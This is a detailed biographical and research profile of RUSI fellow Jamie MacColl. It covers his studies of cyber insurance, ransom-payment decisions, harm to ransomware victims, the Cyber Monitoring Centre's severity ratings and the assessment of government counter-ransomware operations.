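# Jamie MacColl: career and research on ransomware, cybercrime and cyber insurance

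## Education, route into cyber security and posts at RUSI

Jamie MacColl is a Senior Research Fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, where he researches ransomware and other cybercrime. He has written with colleagues on cyber insurance and the harm ransomware does to victims, and he leads the institute's work on offensive cyber operations. He is also the guitarist of the indie rock band Bombay Bicycle Club.

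RUSI was founded in 1831 and is funded by its members and by its research, publications and conferences. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment; the word also refers to the crime itself. Cyber insurance covers losses from cyber incidents, sometimes including ransom payments and the cost of specialist help. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has funded some of MacColl's research, is the part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ that advises businesses, public bodies and individuals on cyber defence.

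### From music to threat intelligence

MacColl spent about ten years as a professional musician with Bombay Bicycle Club, which began as a group of teenagers in Crouch End, north London. After the band announced a break on 29 January 2016, he studied and worked on documentaries for the BBC, according to York Vision's *More of a Lamb Rogan Josh* (2019), a student-press interview. The interview puts both his degrees at Cambridge, but the first was a BA in War Studies from King's College London, according to an old RUSI staff profile, *Jamie MacColl*. He won the Sir Michael Howard Excellence Award there in 2016 and 2018. His Cambridge degree is an MPhil in International Relations and Politics, for which he researched UK policy towards Russia since the end of the Cold War.

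He won a prize in 2016, so he seems to have started at King's before the band announced its break. He also told York Vision that the 2019 reunion shows were his first in four years. A BA from 2015 to 2018 would fit both facts, with the MPhil following soon after.

His first job in cyber security was at Orpheus Cyber, a company that sells cyber threat intelligence, meaning analysis of who attacks computer systems, how and why. He wrote threat and risk assessments for public and private clients. He also managed the company's research on how COVID-19 was changing the threats to organisations, so he was there in 2020. The band was active again by then, with a new album out that January and a twenty-date tour to follow.

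"I don't come from a technical background," MacColl said around autumn 2025 in *EP 174 Ransomware Nation*, an episode of The Security Circle, a podcast for security professionals. He said he studied war and international relations, which led him into threat intelligence. He compared cyber security to rugby, which he played when younger and which has a position for players of every build. In his view, people can enter the field through public policy or an interest in human behaviour, as well as through round-the-clock network monitoring. He thought they need curiosity and a willingness to start again. He still considers himself a musician "on the side".

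MacColl recalled working in threat intelligence at Orpheus just as ransomware was turning from a nuisance on individuals' computers into a serious threat to organisations. When he moved to RUSI, he took up the same problem as a question of government policy.

### Titles and research at RUSI

He joined RUSI between the start of the pandemic and the middle of 2021. *Cyber insurance struggling to counter threat of crime online*, the University of Kent's notice of his first big insurance study, listed him as a Research Analyst on 28 June 2021. The study had taken a year, so he may have joined well before that summer. His remark on The Security Circle that he had worked on ransomware policy for "four or five years" also points to 2020 or 2021.

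He was promoted to research fellow between June 2021 and 18 January 2024, when Claims Magazine (2024) used that title in reporting his appointment to an outside committee. He was a Senior Research Fellow by 10 September 2025, when RUSI's *UK Cyber Effects Network Launches* (2025) quoted him under that title. RUSI's staff list also gives him this title, in a Cyber and Tech group of eleven people under James Sullivan, one of his co-authors on the 2021 report.

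MacColl's research subjects changed as he became more senior. The old profile, from his time as a research fellow, lists cyber insurance and the security risks of globalised technology as his current projects, and includes the uses of history in policymaking among his interests. His fullest recent biography, in the 2026 book *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, describes his research as covering ransomware, other financially motivated cybercrime and the UK's National Cyber Strategy. For its podcast episode *Ep.110 Ransomware in our age of Disorder with Jamie MacColl*, RUSI emphasised national security and the relations between hostile states and criminals, which are closer to his Cambridge work on Russia than the insurance papers were.

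At RUSI, MacColl worked with Sullivan, Sneha Dawda and Conrad Prince, a former director general for operations at GCHQ, on a project that tested the idea of "responsible cyber power" against the UK's objectives and how other countries see the UK. According to RUSI's *Cyber power*, the team shared its results privately with the government.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

MacColl sits on the technical committee of the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that rates the damage cyber incidents do in the UK. Its founders spent the first half of 2023 working out how to estimate the financial cost of cyber attacks and rank them on a five-point scale modelled on the hurricane scale. That October they incorporated the Centre as a company limited by guarantee, Computer Weekly reported. Ciaran Martin, who set up and first led the NCSC, chairs the committee. The other members announced with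 MacColl in January 2024 were Sadie Creese, a professor of cyber security at Oxford; Julian Williams, a professor of finance at Durham; and Dan Jeffery, managing director of Daintta.

When he joined, MacColl told RUSI that he hoped a trusted method of sorting major incidents would improve understanding of "what constitutes a truly systemic incident", roughly one whose damage spreads well beyond the first victim. Insurers worry about these incidents because one can produce claims from many customers at once.

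The Centre began rating incidents publicly in February 2025. The Independent reported at the time that an incident qualifies if it could cost more than £100 million, affects multiple organisations and there is enough data to assess it. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) describes how the Centre then places the incident on a grid, using the number of organisations whose UK operations lost £1,000 or more (the affected population) and their total loss, including the cost of interrupted business. Categories run from one, the least severe, to five.

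Staff and partners carry out an initial review, collect data and model the event before it is categorised, and they aim to finish within 30 days of detecting it, according to *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* by the technology trade body techUK. The evidence includes polling, technical indicators, incident data and first-hand testimony. MacColl and the other committee members review the analysis and decide the category, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Cyber-incident Richter scale ‘a first’*. They often judge the model's output while the victim is still recovering.

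In its first public rating, on 20 June 2025, the committee treated the incidents at two retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, as a single Category 2 event and put the cost at £270 million or more. In late August, an attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production worldwide for several weeks, including at its plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) rated it Category 3 and estimated the UK loss at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. The attack appeared to be the most economically damaging cyber event to hit the country.

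The Centre published its Jaguar Land Rover rating on 22 October, nearly two months after the attack and before the company had fully recovered. It estimated the loss at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that the figure depended heavily on when full production resumed. Most of the loss came from reduced output at the carmaker and its suppliers, so each further week of stoppage would have changed the total. The category is probably more reliable than the estimate in pounds.

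*A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a scale like this would be useful in insurance. An insurer could exclude Category 5 events from a policy in one line, and a reinsurer, which insures insurers, could use a category as the trigger for paying out. But the scale measures only financial losses and the number of organisations that suffered them, so a cancelled operation or a breakdown in someone's health counts only as far as it costs an organisation money. MacColl's own studies of ransomware victims discuss that kind of harm at length.

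### Virtual Routes, RISCS and the Counter Ransomware Initiative

MacColl's other outside posts are less well documented publicly. He is a Senior Research Associate at Virtual Routes, a European think tank. He also represents RUSI at the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of more than 80 countries committed to fighting ransomware. Its members are governments, so he takes part as an outside expert.

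When he recorded The Security Circle, he was also a Project Fellow at the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS), which studies the people, processes and technology behind an organisation's security. The NCSC funds RISCS and the University of Bristol hosts it, according to the University of Kent's *Dr Jason Nurse joins the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS)*, a notice about another of MacColl's co-authors on insurance. RISCS attaches its Project Fellows to particular projects, and MacColl's was probably the one on "cyber statecraft", or how a state pursues its interests through cyber security policy. RUSI, King's College London and the University of Bath were partners in that two-year project, according to King's *Cyber Statecraft in an Age of Systemic Competition*, and Tim Stevens of King's led it. MacColl's biography in *New Thinking on UK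 Cyber Effects* (2026) does not include the RISCS post, so the post had probably ended by the time the book came out.

### The UK Cyber Effects Network and its first book

MacColl leads RUSI's work on the UK Cyber Effects Network, which the institute has run since September 2025. Cyber effects operations are offensive operations that add, delete or manipulate data on an adversary's systems to produce a physical, virtual or cognitive effect. In the UK they are largely the responsibility of the National Cyber Force, which the government created in 2020, drawing on the operational experience of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. In 2023 the force published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, which promised that its operations would be accountable, precise and calibrated. The force also accepted that it needed a "license to operate" from the public, and RUSI's *UK Cyber Effects Network* presents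 the Network as a response to this.

The National Cyber Force funds the Network and RUSI administers it. In the first year, the team held workshops on the role of private companies, cyber campaigning and the difficulties of research in this area. It also ran a full-day scenario exercise, a research symposium and a fellowship for eleven people early in their careers. RUSI and the force renewed the arrangement on 7 May, with plans for a larger second group of fellows (RUSI, 2026). In the RUSI announcement, MacColl said of the first group that "we learned as much from the Fellows as they learned from us".

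*New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* is the Network's first major publication. MacColl edited it with Stevens, Emma De Angelis and Pia Hüsch. De Angelis had edited the *RUSI Journal* until 2025, and Hüsch, a RUSI research fellow, has a doctorate on offensive cyber operations in international law. The Network issued an open call for abstracts in September 2025. The editors chose several papers from the replies and commissioned the rest, preferring early- and mid-career researchers and practitioners where possible. The publication has seven chapters and a concluding discussion, written by academics, people in industry, a serving Royal Air Force officer and a National Cyber Force official who signs as "DW".

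In their introduction, MacColl and his co-editors ask why so little research exists on how the UK conducts these operations. They argue that American scholars dominate the subject, and that some of them work with or have access to the organisations that carry out such operations. Researchers studying the UK have almost no primary evidence about what the National Cyber Force has done, and they struggle to find funding. The editors also ask whether the UK's public promise of precision, accountability and calibration puts it at a disadvantage against its adversaries, and perhaps even its allies; whether a state with limited resources can keep up the persistent campaigning that American strategists recommend; and how the UK could expand its cyber capabilities in a conflict.

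The contributors disagree on the first question. Charl van der Walt and his co-authors think the three principles can strengthen British operations if the UK applies them to the wider contest over what people believe, where Russia and China already concentrate their efforts. Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos conclude that the commitment to responsibility may hamper the UK in wartime. DW, looking ahead to the 2030s, suggests that the UK should reconsider some of its operating principles. Only the chapter by Monica Kello and Richard Harknett touches directly on MacColl's usual subject. They use the National Crime Agency's operation against the ransomware group LockBit to show how a campaign can erode trust within a criminal network.

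The National Cyber Force funded the book, its commander wrote the foreword, and the editors thank the force for its support throughout. According to the disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of RUSI or the force, and chapters by government employees do not represent official policy. The chapters partly support this, since several contributors criticise the force's doctrine, though mostly from one side. In the editors' summaries, contributors ask whether the UK is too restrained, or how it could do more within the law, and none argues for fewer offensive operations. The Network has already closed its call for papers for a second volume, on "Optimising Cyber Effects Operations for Conflict".

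## Studies of cyber insurance

MacColl has studied whether cyber insurance makes the organisations that buy it more secure, and whether it encourages ransomware victims to pay. His first project, which produced a RUSI paper in 2021, dealt mostly with security. A larger second project led to another RUSI paper and two journal articles in 2023, all about ransomware.

### Does insurance make policyholders more secure?

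Insurers lose money when customers claim, so they have a reason to push for better security. Other insurers have reduced risks in this way, by setting up the first fire departments after the Great Fire of London and later by encouraging carmakers to fit airbags. In *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) asked whether cyber insurers were having a similar effect on security. Jason Nurse is a cyber security academic at the University of Kent who takes an interdisciplinary approach to the subject. The paper does not specify what each of the three authors contributed, but it credits Rebecca Lucas, formerly of RUSI, with work on the literature review and data collection.

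The NCSC and RISCS funded the year-long project. The team interviewed 53 people between July 2020 and January 2021, 33 of them from the insurance industry and the others from business, research and government. It also tested its findings at two online workshops in November 2020, one with eight participants and one with 31.

They found that insurance could improve security in several ways, but that none was working well. Insurers first assess a customer's security. A large company might face site visits and interviews, while a small one might answer as few as four questions, because a thorough check would cost the insurer too much. Some insurers also scanned customers' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, much as attackers do. One of them, Corvus, reported that its scans had cut ransomware claims by 65% over about six months in 2020, but the researchers found no strong evidence that scans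 generally led customers to fix anything.

Price should be a stronger incentive, since an insurer can charge careful customers less. Several insurers said they did this, but mostly based on a subjective view of the customer's risk. The paper cites an earlier study of pricing formulas filed with US regulators, which found that 45% of the formulas did not include security measures. Insurers also tended to reward customers for protections they already had, which gives a badly defended company little reason to add new ones. A representative of an industry body had asked insurers whether Cyber Essentials, the UK government's basic security certificate, made a policy cheaper. They replied that it was nice to have but probably would not affect the price.

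An insurer could instead write security requirements into the contract and refuse to pay if the customer ignored them. Most did not, because they feared losing customers to competitors that would offer cover without the conditions. The authors call this a "race to the bottom", with too many insurers chasing too little business.

Expert services were the most successful part of cyber insurance. To limit the damage after an attack, a policy could give a small company quick access to incident responders, lawyers and public relations advisers it would struggle to find alone. But in a 2020 government survey, 54% of insured UK businesses had no cover for incident response. Insurers also offered services meant to prevent attacks, such as staff training and password managers, but few customers used them.

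Insurers also had too little data to know which protections worked. In 2018 the average insurer had seven years of claims records. Criminals' methods changed so fast that one interviewee thought most of the older data was useless. Insurers would not pool their records because they saw the data as a competitive advantage.

Another worry was that insured companies would neglect security, a problem economists call moral hazard. Some insurers had seen small businesses do this, but MacColl and colleagues found no strong evidence that it was common. They reasoned that insured companies still had an incentive to protect themselves, because a policy cannot repair a damaged reputation and many buyers doubted it would pay out in full.

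The paper makes 13 recommendations. For security, the main ones are:

- Insurers should agree minimum requirements for businesses with 11 to 250 employees, based on Cyber Essentials.
- The Treasury and the government's digital department should bring insurers together to set up an exchange for claims data.
- The government should require its suppliers to hold cyber insurance.
- Insurers should make ransomware cover conditional on basic protections, including prompt software updates and regular backups.

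The authors also wanted the Treasury to study a government-backed fund for losses too large for insurers to bear. They decided against recommending compulsory insurance for all small businesses, partly because the market was too immature to provide it.

### What changed when insurers started losing money

Four more academics joined the second project: Gareth Mott (politics and international relations) and Sarah Turner (computing) from Kent, Edward Cartwright (accounting, finance and economics) from De Montfort University, and Anna Cartwright from Oxford Brookes Business School. The NCSC and RISCS again funded 12 months of work. The team interviewed 65 people between September 2021 and February 2022 and held an online workshop with 49 participants that February.

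By then the market had become what insurers call "hard", meaning that sellers set the terms. Ransomware claims among clients of the broker Aon rose by 323% between early 2019 and late 2021, and many of the largest US insurers lost money on cyber policies. They responded by raising prices, cutting cover and asking customers harder questions.

*Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) reports that security requirements became much stricter. To get ransomware cover, nearly all organisations except the smallest needed off-site backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity as well as a password). One underwriter would refuse applicants with an exposed remote-access connection until they closed it. Some insurers also became quicker at warning existing customers. When a serious flaw in Microsoft Exchange emerged in 2021, one insurer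 scanned all its customers and found 750 affected. It said that within a couple of weeks of calls and emails, only five or six still had the flaw.

This was a clear improvement on 2020, when similar interviewees had described an industry that required almost nothing. But the researchers could not tell whether the new requirements reduced attacks. An executive at a specialist insurer told the workshop that its data did not clearly show that multi-factor authentication made much difference. Insurers still struggled to learn from claims, partly because thorough investigations are expensive and because lawyers, especially in the US, sometimes withheld the investigators' reports in case of a lawsuit.

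The stricter terms also shut some organisations out. In *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) used the same interviews and workshop, which together involved 96 people, to study who could still get cover. They found that some organisations could not buy a policy however good their security was, because insurers avoided their whole industry. Others could get one but wondered whether it was worth the money, and considered setting aside their own funds instead. The stricter terms may not yet have affected the smallest businesses.

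Insurance was therefore improving security mainly among organisations that could buy it, and few bought a dedicated policy. About 6% of UK businesses had one in the government's 2021 survey and 7% in the 2023 survey. Mott and colleagues concluded that insurance could at best help those with access to it, alongside action by others. The interviews took place before the policy renewals of January 2023, so both publications describe the market of 2021 and early 2022, and their account of prices and availability is out of date.

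### Does insurance encourage victims to pay?

In January 2021 the former head of the NCSC accused insurers of funding organised crime by covering ransoms. Critics argued that insurance increased payments for two main reasons. First, a ransom may cost an insurer less than covering weeks of lost business, so the insurer has a reason to recommend paying. Second, a policy gives a small company money it would not otherwise have, which makes it easier to meet a large demand. Some critics added that criminals sought out insured victims.

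The 2021 paper found no clear evidence that insurers were encouraging payment, but it left open how far they had contributed to the growth of ransomware. In the 2023 RUSI paper, which addressed that question, MacColl and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that victims with insurance were much more likely to pay.

Almost all interviewees, even incident responders and security practitioners who blamed the insurance industry for ransomware, said that insurers did not tell victims whether to pay. The best-known counterexample was Lake City in Florida, whose spokesperson told the news organisation ProPublica in 2019 that the insurer had made the decision for the city. Someone directly involved told the researchers that the spokesperson was mistaken and that the advice had come from an outside lawyer. This single anonymous account weakens the example but does not settle what happened.

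Insurers had more influence over reimbursement. Many policies required the insurer's written consent before it would reimburse a ransom, and insurers said they agreed only as a "last resort", a term few policies defined. A US broker had never seen an insurer overrule a client who had decided to pay, and insurers seem to have refused mainly when a payment might break sanctions. This supports the claim that victims decided whether to pay, but it also suggests that insurers did little to stop them.

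The researchers found several ways insurance might reduce ransom payments. It covers the cost of recovery, so a victim can afford to refuse. It also provides specialists who may know of a free decryption key or a way to repair the backups. These specialists can also help delay the decision, and a director at a ransomware recovery firm said that a delay of even a few days made payment less likely. Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases, reported that 41% of its clients paid in 2022, down from 76% in 2019. Better backups and police action may explain part of that fall, and the figures do not separate insured clients from uninsured ones.

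Insurance also pushed payments up in some ways, or at least made them harder to resist. Some criminals searched a victim's files for its insurance policy and used the limit in negotiations. In a leaked training manual, the Conti ransomware group told its affiliates to look for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". The security company NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that a stolen policy severely limited the victim's options. The researchers accepted that this probably inflated some ransoms, especially for small companies whose cover was much larger than their cash reserves. They did not know how often it happened, and a victim's revenue seemed to matter more to the price.

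The researchers found less support for the idea that criminals chose victims because they were insured. A member of the REvil group had called insured companies "one of the tastiest morsels". But most attackers got in by sending mass emails or scanning for weak systems, neither of which reveals who has a policy. Criminals who sold access to hacked networks usually advertised the victim's country, industry and revenue, and the researchers found only one advertisement that mentioned insurance.

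Good backups let a victim restore locked files, but they do not stop criminals from publishing stolen data. One claims manager said that customers who paid usually did so because of the threat of publication. Some negotiators advised against paying in these cases, since the victim must notify regulators anyway and cannot check that the criminals have deleted the data. Lawyers, who ran the response to many insured incidents, sometimes advised paying because they worried about lawsuits.

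The authors thought insurance might have encouraged more ransom payments in earlier years, when ransoms were smaller and insurers competed mainly on price. A director at a recovery firm described that period as a "wild west" in which companies paid long before they had run out of options.

### What the interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to find out how these decisions work, including who joins the calls, what the contracts require and whose advice counts. However, they cannot measure how often insured victims pay ransoms. That would take records of many attacks on insured and uninsured victims that were similar in size and suffered similar damage, and the project had no such data.

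Thirty of the 65 interviewees worked in the insurance industry, which had an interest in rejecting the accusation, and only seven came from organisations that buy insurance. The researchers picked people for their expertise and then asked them to suggest others, so the sample does not represent victims in general. The more persuasive witnesses are the incident responders who criticised insurers but agreed that insurers rarely gave orders.

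The main finding, a lack of compelling evidence that insured victims are "much more likely" to pay, also leaves open the possibility that they are somewhat more likely to pay, and it reveals little about whether they pay larger sums. Simple surveys do not settle the matter either. In one by the security company Sophos, cited by Mott and colleagues, 89% of recent ransomware victims had insurance, compared with 70% of other organisations. Criminals may have preferred insured targets, but victims may equally have bought a policy after the attack.

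### A model of the decision

The second journal article, *How cyber insurance influences the ransomware payment decision* (2023), by Anna Cartwright, Edward Cartwright, MacColl and their colleagues, combines a formal model with the project's interviews and UK government survey data. In the model, the victim compares the cost of paying with the cost of refusing. Insurance changes both costs, so it can make payment more or less likely.

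These figures are illustrative and do not come from the article. Criminals demand £500,000 from a company. If it pays, it also loses £150,000 in repairs and lost trade, for a total of £650,000. If it refuses, it loses £700,000 while it rebuilds its systems. With better backups, refusing would cost £600,000.

| Situation | Cost to the company of paying | Cost to the company of refusing | Cheaper choice |
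|---|---|---|---|
| Poor backups, no insurance | £650,000 | £700,000 | Pay |
| Poor backups, policy covers all losses except the ransom | £500,000 | £0 | Refuse |
| Better backups, no insurance | £650,000 | £600,000 | Refuse |
| Better backups, policy covers the ransom and up to £300,000 of other losses | £0 | £300,000 | Pay |

Insurance stops a payment in the first pair of rows and causes one in the second. If a policy covered everything, the company would lose no money whether or not it paid the ransom, and its choice would depend on speed, reputation and the advice it received. The insurer would still save £50,000 if a company with poor backups paid, which is the incentive critics had in mind. A large enough ransom would reverse that incentive, and some underwriters told the researchers that demands on medium-sized companies had begun to exceed the cost of several weeks' downtime.

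This helps explain why experienced people disagreed so sharply about insurance. They had seen different policies and attacks, and large effects in opposite directions could cancel out in an average across all victims.

### Conditions on payment or a ban

In 2021 MacColl and colleagues took no side on banning ransom payments, but asked the government to review the idea urgently and make recommendations within three to six months. They warned that under a ban some victims would pay in secret, which would make attacks harder to track. Hospitals and energy companies would probably need an exemption, and criminals might then attack them more. They thought stopping insurers from covering ransoms would probably achieve little, since most organisations outside the US had no cyber insurance and many victims would still be desperate to restore their services.

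By 2023, MacColl and colleagues favoured "ransom discipline", an idea from Anja Shortland's research on kidnapping, in which insurers help keep payments low and predictable. They wanted fewer victims to pay, and those who did to pay less, without making criminals of them. They did not support an outright ban on payments or an end to insurance cover for ransoms. Their approach differs from the UK's later plan for a targeted payment ban.

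Under their proposals, insurers would reimburse a ransom only if the victim had checked for sanctions, told law enforcement and shown in writing that it had exhausted the alternatives. Insurers would send customers only to response firms with a record of resolving attacks without payment. Another proposal was for the government to consider licensing the companies that pay ransoms in cryptocurrency for victims. At least one such company reportedly took a percentage of each payment, which gave it little reason to bargain hard.

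These conditions depend on insurers agreeing to them, and MacColl's own research gave reasons to doubt that they would. The 2021 paper had already recommended that insurers make customers report an attack before paying. The 2023 paper repeated the recommendation and added that regulators should force insurers to comply if they made no progress. It also placed some of the responsibility on the state, saying that Action Fraud, the national service for reporting cybercrime, needed long-delayed reforms and that the police and NCSC had to show that reporting an attack led to results. Even if insurers adopted the conditions, they would bind only victims with insurance.

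## Studies of ransomware victims and of government action against ransomware

After the insurance studies, MacColl studied how ransomware attacks affect victims and the people who depend on them. In November 2022 he, Nurse and Pia Hüsch argued in RUSI's *Beyond the Bottom Line* that governments, practitioners and researchers had too little data on victims. The NCSC and RISCS funded 12 months of research by RUSI and the University of Kent, which led to two RUSI papers and a journal article in 2024. Sullivan, Mott and Turner were again on the team.

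### Who took part

MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues (2024) based the first paper, *The Scourge of Ransomware*, on 42 interviews held between November 2022 and March 2023. Twenty interviewees came from victim organisations: four in education, three in technology, five in government at various levels, and eight in other businesses and a charity. The other 22 included seven incident responders, four lawyers, and officials from the NCSC and law enforcement. The team also ran two online workshops, with 26 and 21 participants, and used the second to check its findings. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2024) put the total number of participants at 83 in their journal article, *There was a bit of PTSD every time I walked through the office door*.

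Victims rarely discuss attacks, for legal reasons, to protect their reputation, or because they fear the criminals. In a CyberWire podcast interview, *Understanding the multi-tiered impact of ransomware*, MacColl said he had thought about the research for a long time and knew it would be hard to get victims to talk. The methods section does not explain how the authors found the 20 victims who agreed. The authors warn that relying on organisations willing to speak may have biased the results.

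The sample has more public bodies than private companies and very few small or medium-sized businesses. None of the 20 organisations had closed because of an attack. The incident responders and insurers could recall few closures, but they would never have heard of businesses that could not afford a responder or a policy. The team focused on organisations that criminals had attacked directly, so its evidence on patients, pupils and council residents comes largely from specialists, press reports and other research.

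### Three orders of harm

MacColl and colleagues sort the harm by how far it falls from the original attack:

- **First-order harm** affects the organisation that the criminals target and its staff. After an attack on one group of schools, some teachers permanently lost 20 years' worth of teaching materials.
- **Second-order harm** affects people and organisations that depend on the victim. When the Conti group attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive, 513 patients had their cancer treatment disrupted.
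- **Third-order harm** is the cumulative effect of many incidents on society, the economy and national security. One example is a loss of faith in public services.

Within each order, they look for five types of harm, taken from a 2018 classification: physical or digital, financial, reputational, psychological and social.

Some of the digital harm came from the response, as several victims disconnected their systems from the internet for days or weeks while they worked out how far the criminals had got. When computers failed, schools also lost control of doors, gates and fire systems, and another victim in education lost control of the fridges and freezers that held its research samples.

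The ransom was often a small part of the financial harm. Victims paid for responders, lawyers, overtime and new equipment, and lost income while they could not work. A charity had to wait an extra month to collect £3 million in membership renewals. An executive at a tiny consultancy said they would have lost their house without cyber insurance. Few organisations knew the full cost, partly because many of the attacks came during or soon after the pandemic, which also disrupted their finances.

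Victims often worried about their reputation more than they needed to. Clients could be sympathetic, especially if the company kept working and protected their data. At one professional services firm, the attack damaged its reputation more among staff than among clients, and some staff left.

The harm to staff was mainly psychological. IT teams were affected most, because they understood how serious the attack was and felt responsible for preventing it. One engineering company brought in a post-traumatic stress support team. An interviewee in education thought paying a ransom was unethical and was still troubled that their institution had paid one to keep students from falling behind. One victim said the attack had brought them close to suicide.

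Physical harm ranged from lost sleep to a heart attack that required surgery. The victim blamed the heart attack largely on the stress of managing the incident, though an interview cannot establish the cause. The authors describe such serious illness as exceptional. Social harm included quarrels at work and missed family life. One man coordinating a response looked after an IT technician's child so that the technician could keep working.

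The paper's evidence is less direct for harms further removed from the attack. It has well-documented cases of second-order harm, such as a disabled resident of Hackney in London who could not get social care for several months after criminals attacked the council. It also cites an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, from 2016 to 2021. In a survey it cites, 24% of US healthcare professionals said excess deaths at their hospital had risen after an attack, but the survey measured only what staff believed.

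Third-order harm is harder still to demonstrate. Hüsch told CyberWire that even a single organisation struggled to separate the effects of an attack from those of the pandemic, let alone a whole country. Some studies have measured part of this harm, including one cited in *Beyond the Bottom Line* that found local people's trust in government fell sharply after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf. But the case for most third-order harm rests on a reasonable argument about the combined effect of many incidents, which the interviews could not test.

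### Why stolen data is worth less to criminals

Since late 2019, many ransomware groups have stolen data as well as locking it, and some now only steal it. MacColl and colleagues found that people indirectly affected by an attack suffer more when criminals lock systems than when they steal and leak data. A hospital that cannot open its records has to cancel treatment, whereas a leak may have no visible effect on most of the people named in it.

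The researchers also found no evidence that ransomware groups were systematically using stolen personal data for fraud. At the time, such fraud earned criminals less than locking victims out of their systems and data and demanding payment. The researchers suggest that victims could consider this when deciding whether to pay.

Victims who pay mainly to stop publication, like those a claims manager described in the insurance research, may therefore be getting less for their money than they think. But some data is much more dangerous to expose. Interviewees raised the possibility that a leak could reveal where survivors of domestic abuse had moved. The researchers would also have struggled to detect fraud, because an organisation may never learn that someone misused a former customer's details a year later.

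### What makes the experience better or worse

*'Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted'* (Hüsch, Mott and MacColl, 2024), the second paper, came out on 2 July 2024. It used the same interviews to examine why some victims had a worse experience than others, and identified timing, size, preparation, workplace culture and outside help as important factors. The first paper has examples of how each can matter.

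According to RUSI's summary of the second paper, an attack might come after an organisation had improved its security or at an already stressful time, such as the start of a school year. Criminals often chose weekends and public holidays, when organisations react more slowly. Some employers were able to pay their staff only because the attack came just after payday.

An organisation's size matters partly because the owner of a very small business can hardly separate its losses from their own. Preparation gives people steps to follow in the first hours after an attack, which one victim called "quite horrific" until the facts became clearer.

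Workplace culture affects who is blamed for an attack. One employee who had done nothing wrong left after colleagues kept mentioning that the hacker had used that employee's account. People outside the response team could also feel shut out when managers told them little. Mott and colleagues also emphasise leadership culture and communication during the crisis.

Outside help could make matters better or worse. One firm's IT staff felt challenged by the external team the firm hired, and the two groups duplicated each other's work. Several victims worried for a long time that they might be fined by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, whose decisions can take months or years. Hüsch and colleagues also found that victims were unsure of the role of the NCSC, which had helped fund the study.

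Their first recommendation is to put the psychological impact at the centre of victim support. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *New RUSI Report Exposes Psychological Toll of Ransomware, Urges Action* that this applies to everyone who responds to an incident. That would include the lawyers, insurers and technical specialists who usually concentrate on liability, cost and systems. Money is one obstacle, since insurance did not typically cover counselling for staff, according to the first paper.

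The interviews support the recommendation well, since victims and responders independently said that people overlooked the psychological harm. The relative importance of the five factors is much less certain. The 20 victims differed in many ways, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of better preparation or a kinder manager.

### Measuring government action against ransomware groups

Governments also try to reduce harm by acting against the criminals. MacColl, Max Smeets of Virtual Routes and Sophie Williams-Dunning, a research analyst at RUSI, wrote about how to judge the results in *Assessing the impact of counter-ransomware interventions*, an article for the online magazine Binding Hook. The full study, *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, is by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, including Bob Herczeg of Virtual Routes. It is the fourth in a series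 by RUSI and Virtual Routes, and the German Federal Foreign Office supported it. RUSI lists both publications without a date.

Virtual Routes also keeps a public record of government action against ransomware. It covers arrests, sanctions, recovered ransom payments and takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), according to Cybil Portal's *Ransomware Countermeasures Tracker* (2025). An October update added 24 entries, 20 of them for July to September 2026, according to Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026). The record shows how active governments are, but a long list of operations could mean either that the operations are working or that governments have to keep repeating them.

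Sanctions show why a single test of success would not work for government action against ransomware. In February 2023 the UK and US sanctioned seven members of the Conti/Trickbot group, which had attacked at least 149 UK individuals and businesses. These were the UK's first sanctions against ransomware criminals, according to the workshop report *UK's Ransomware Sanctions* (MacColl et al., 2025). One aim was to expose the criminals' identities, which sanctions can do without putting anyone in prison or taking a server offline.

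Smeets and colleagues propose four measures, which allow for a graded assessment:

| Measure | What it covers, roughly |
|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the action damaged its target |
| Scope | How much of the criminal world it affected |
| Longevity and reversibility | How long the damage lasted and how easily the criminals could undo it |
| Signalling value | What message it sent to criminals and others |

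They also distinguish the effect of government action on one group from its effect on ransomware as a whole, and warn against mistaking publicity for impact. They apply the framework to the ransomware groups REvil, Hive and LockBit and to the botnet Emotet.

The operation against LockBit in early 2024 shows that the same action can rate differently on different measures. The UK's National Crime Agency took over the group's website and said it had compromised the group's entire infrastructure, exposed some of its leaders and seized decryption keys, according to the security company S-RM (2025). This suggests high severity, and exposing the leaders also had signalling value. But S-RM also found that attacks overall kept rising as other groups took LockBit's share, so the operation seems to have had a much smaller effect on ransomware as a whole.

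Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the number of attacks might have risen faster without the operation. Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that there is no standard way to measure how well takedowns work, but judged that even a temporary disruption probably spares many victims.

Criminal groups also change for reasons unrelated to the police. TheGentlemen, a recent ransomware group, reportedly broke away from the larger group Qilin in 2025 after a dispute over payments (BushidoToken, 2026, *UK Cybercrime Journal*). If police had made an arrest that month, observers could easily have credited them with the split. It is also hard to say what caused a fall in payments when several countries act against a group at once while its potential victims improve their backups.

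Will Lyne and MacColl argued in RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* in August 2026 that cybercriminals typically innovate when they lose a source of income. An operation that looks effective after six months may therefore push criminals towards a new method that appears only later. The framework requires evaluators to state which effect they mean and how long they expect it to last, but it does not remove these problems.

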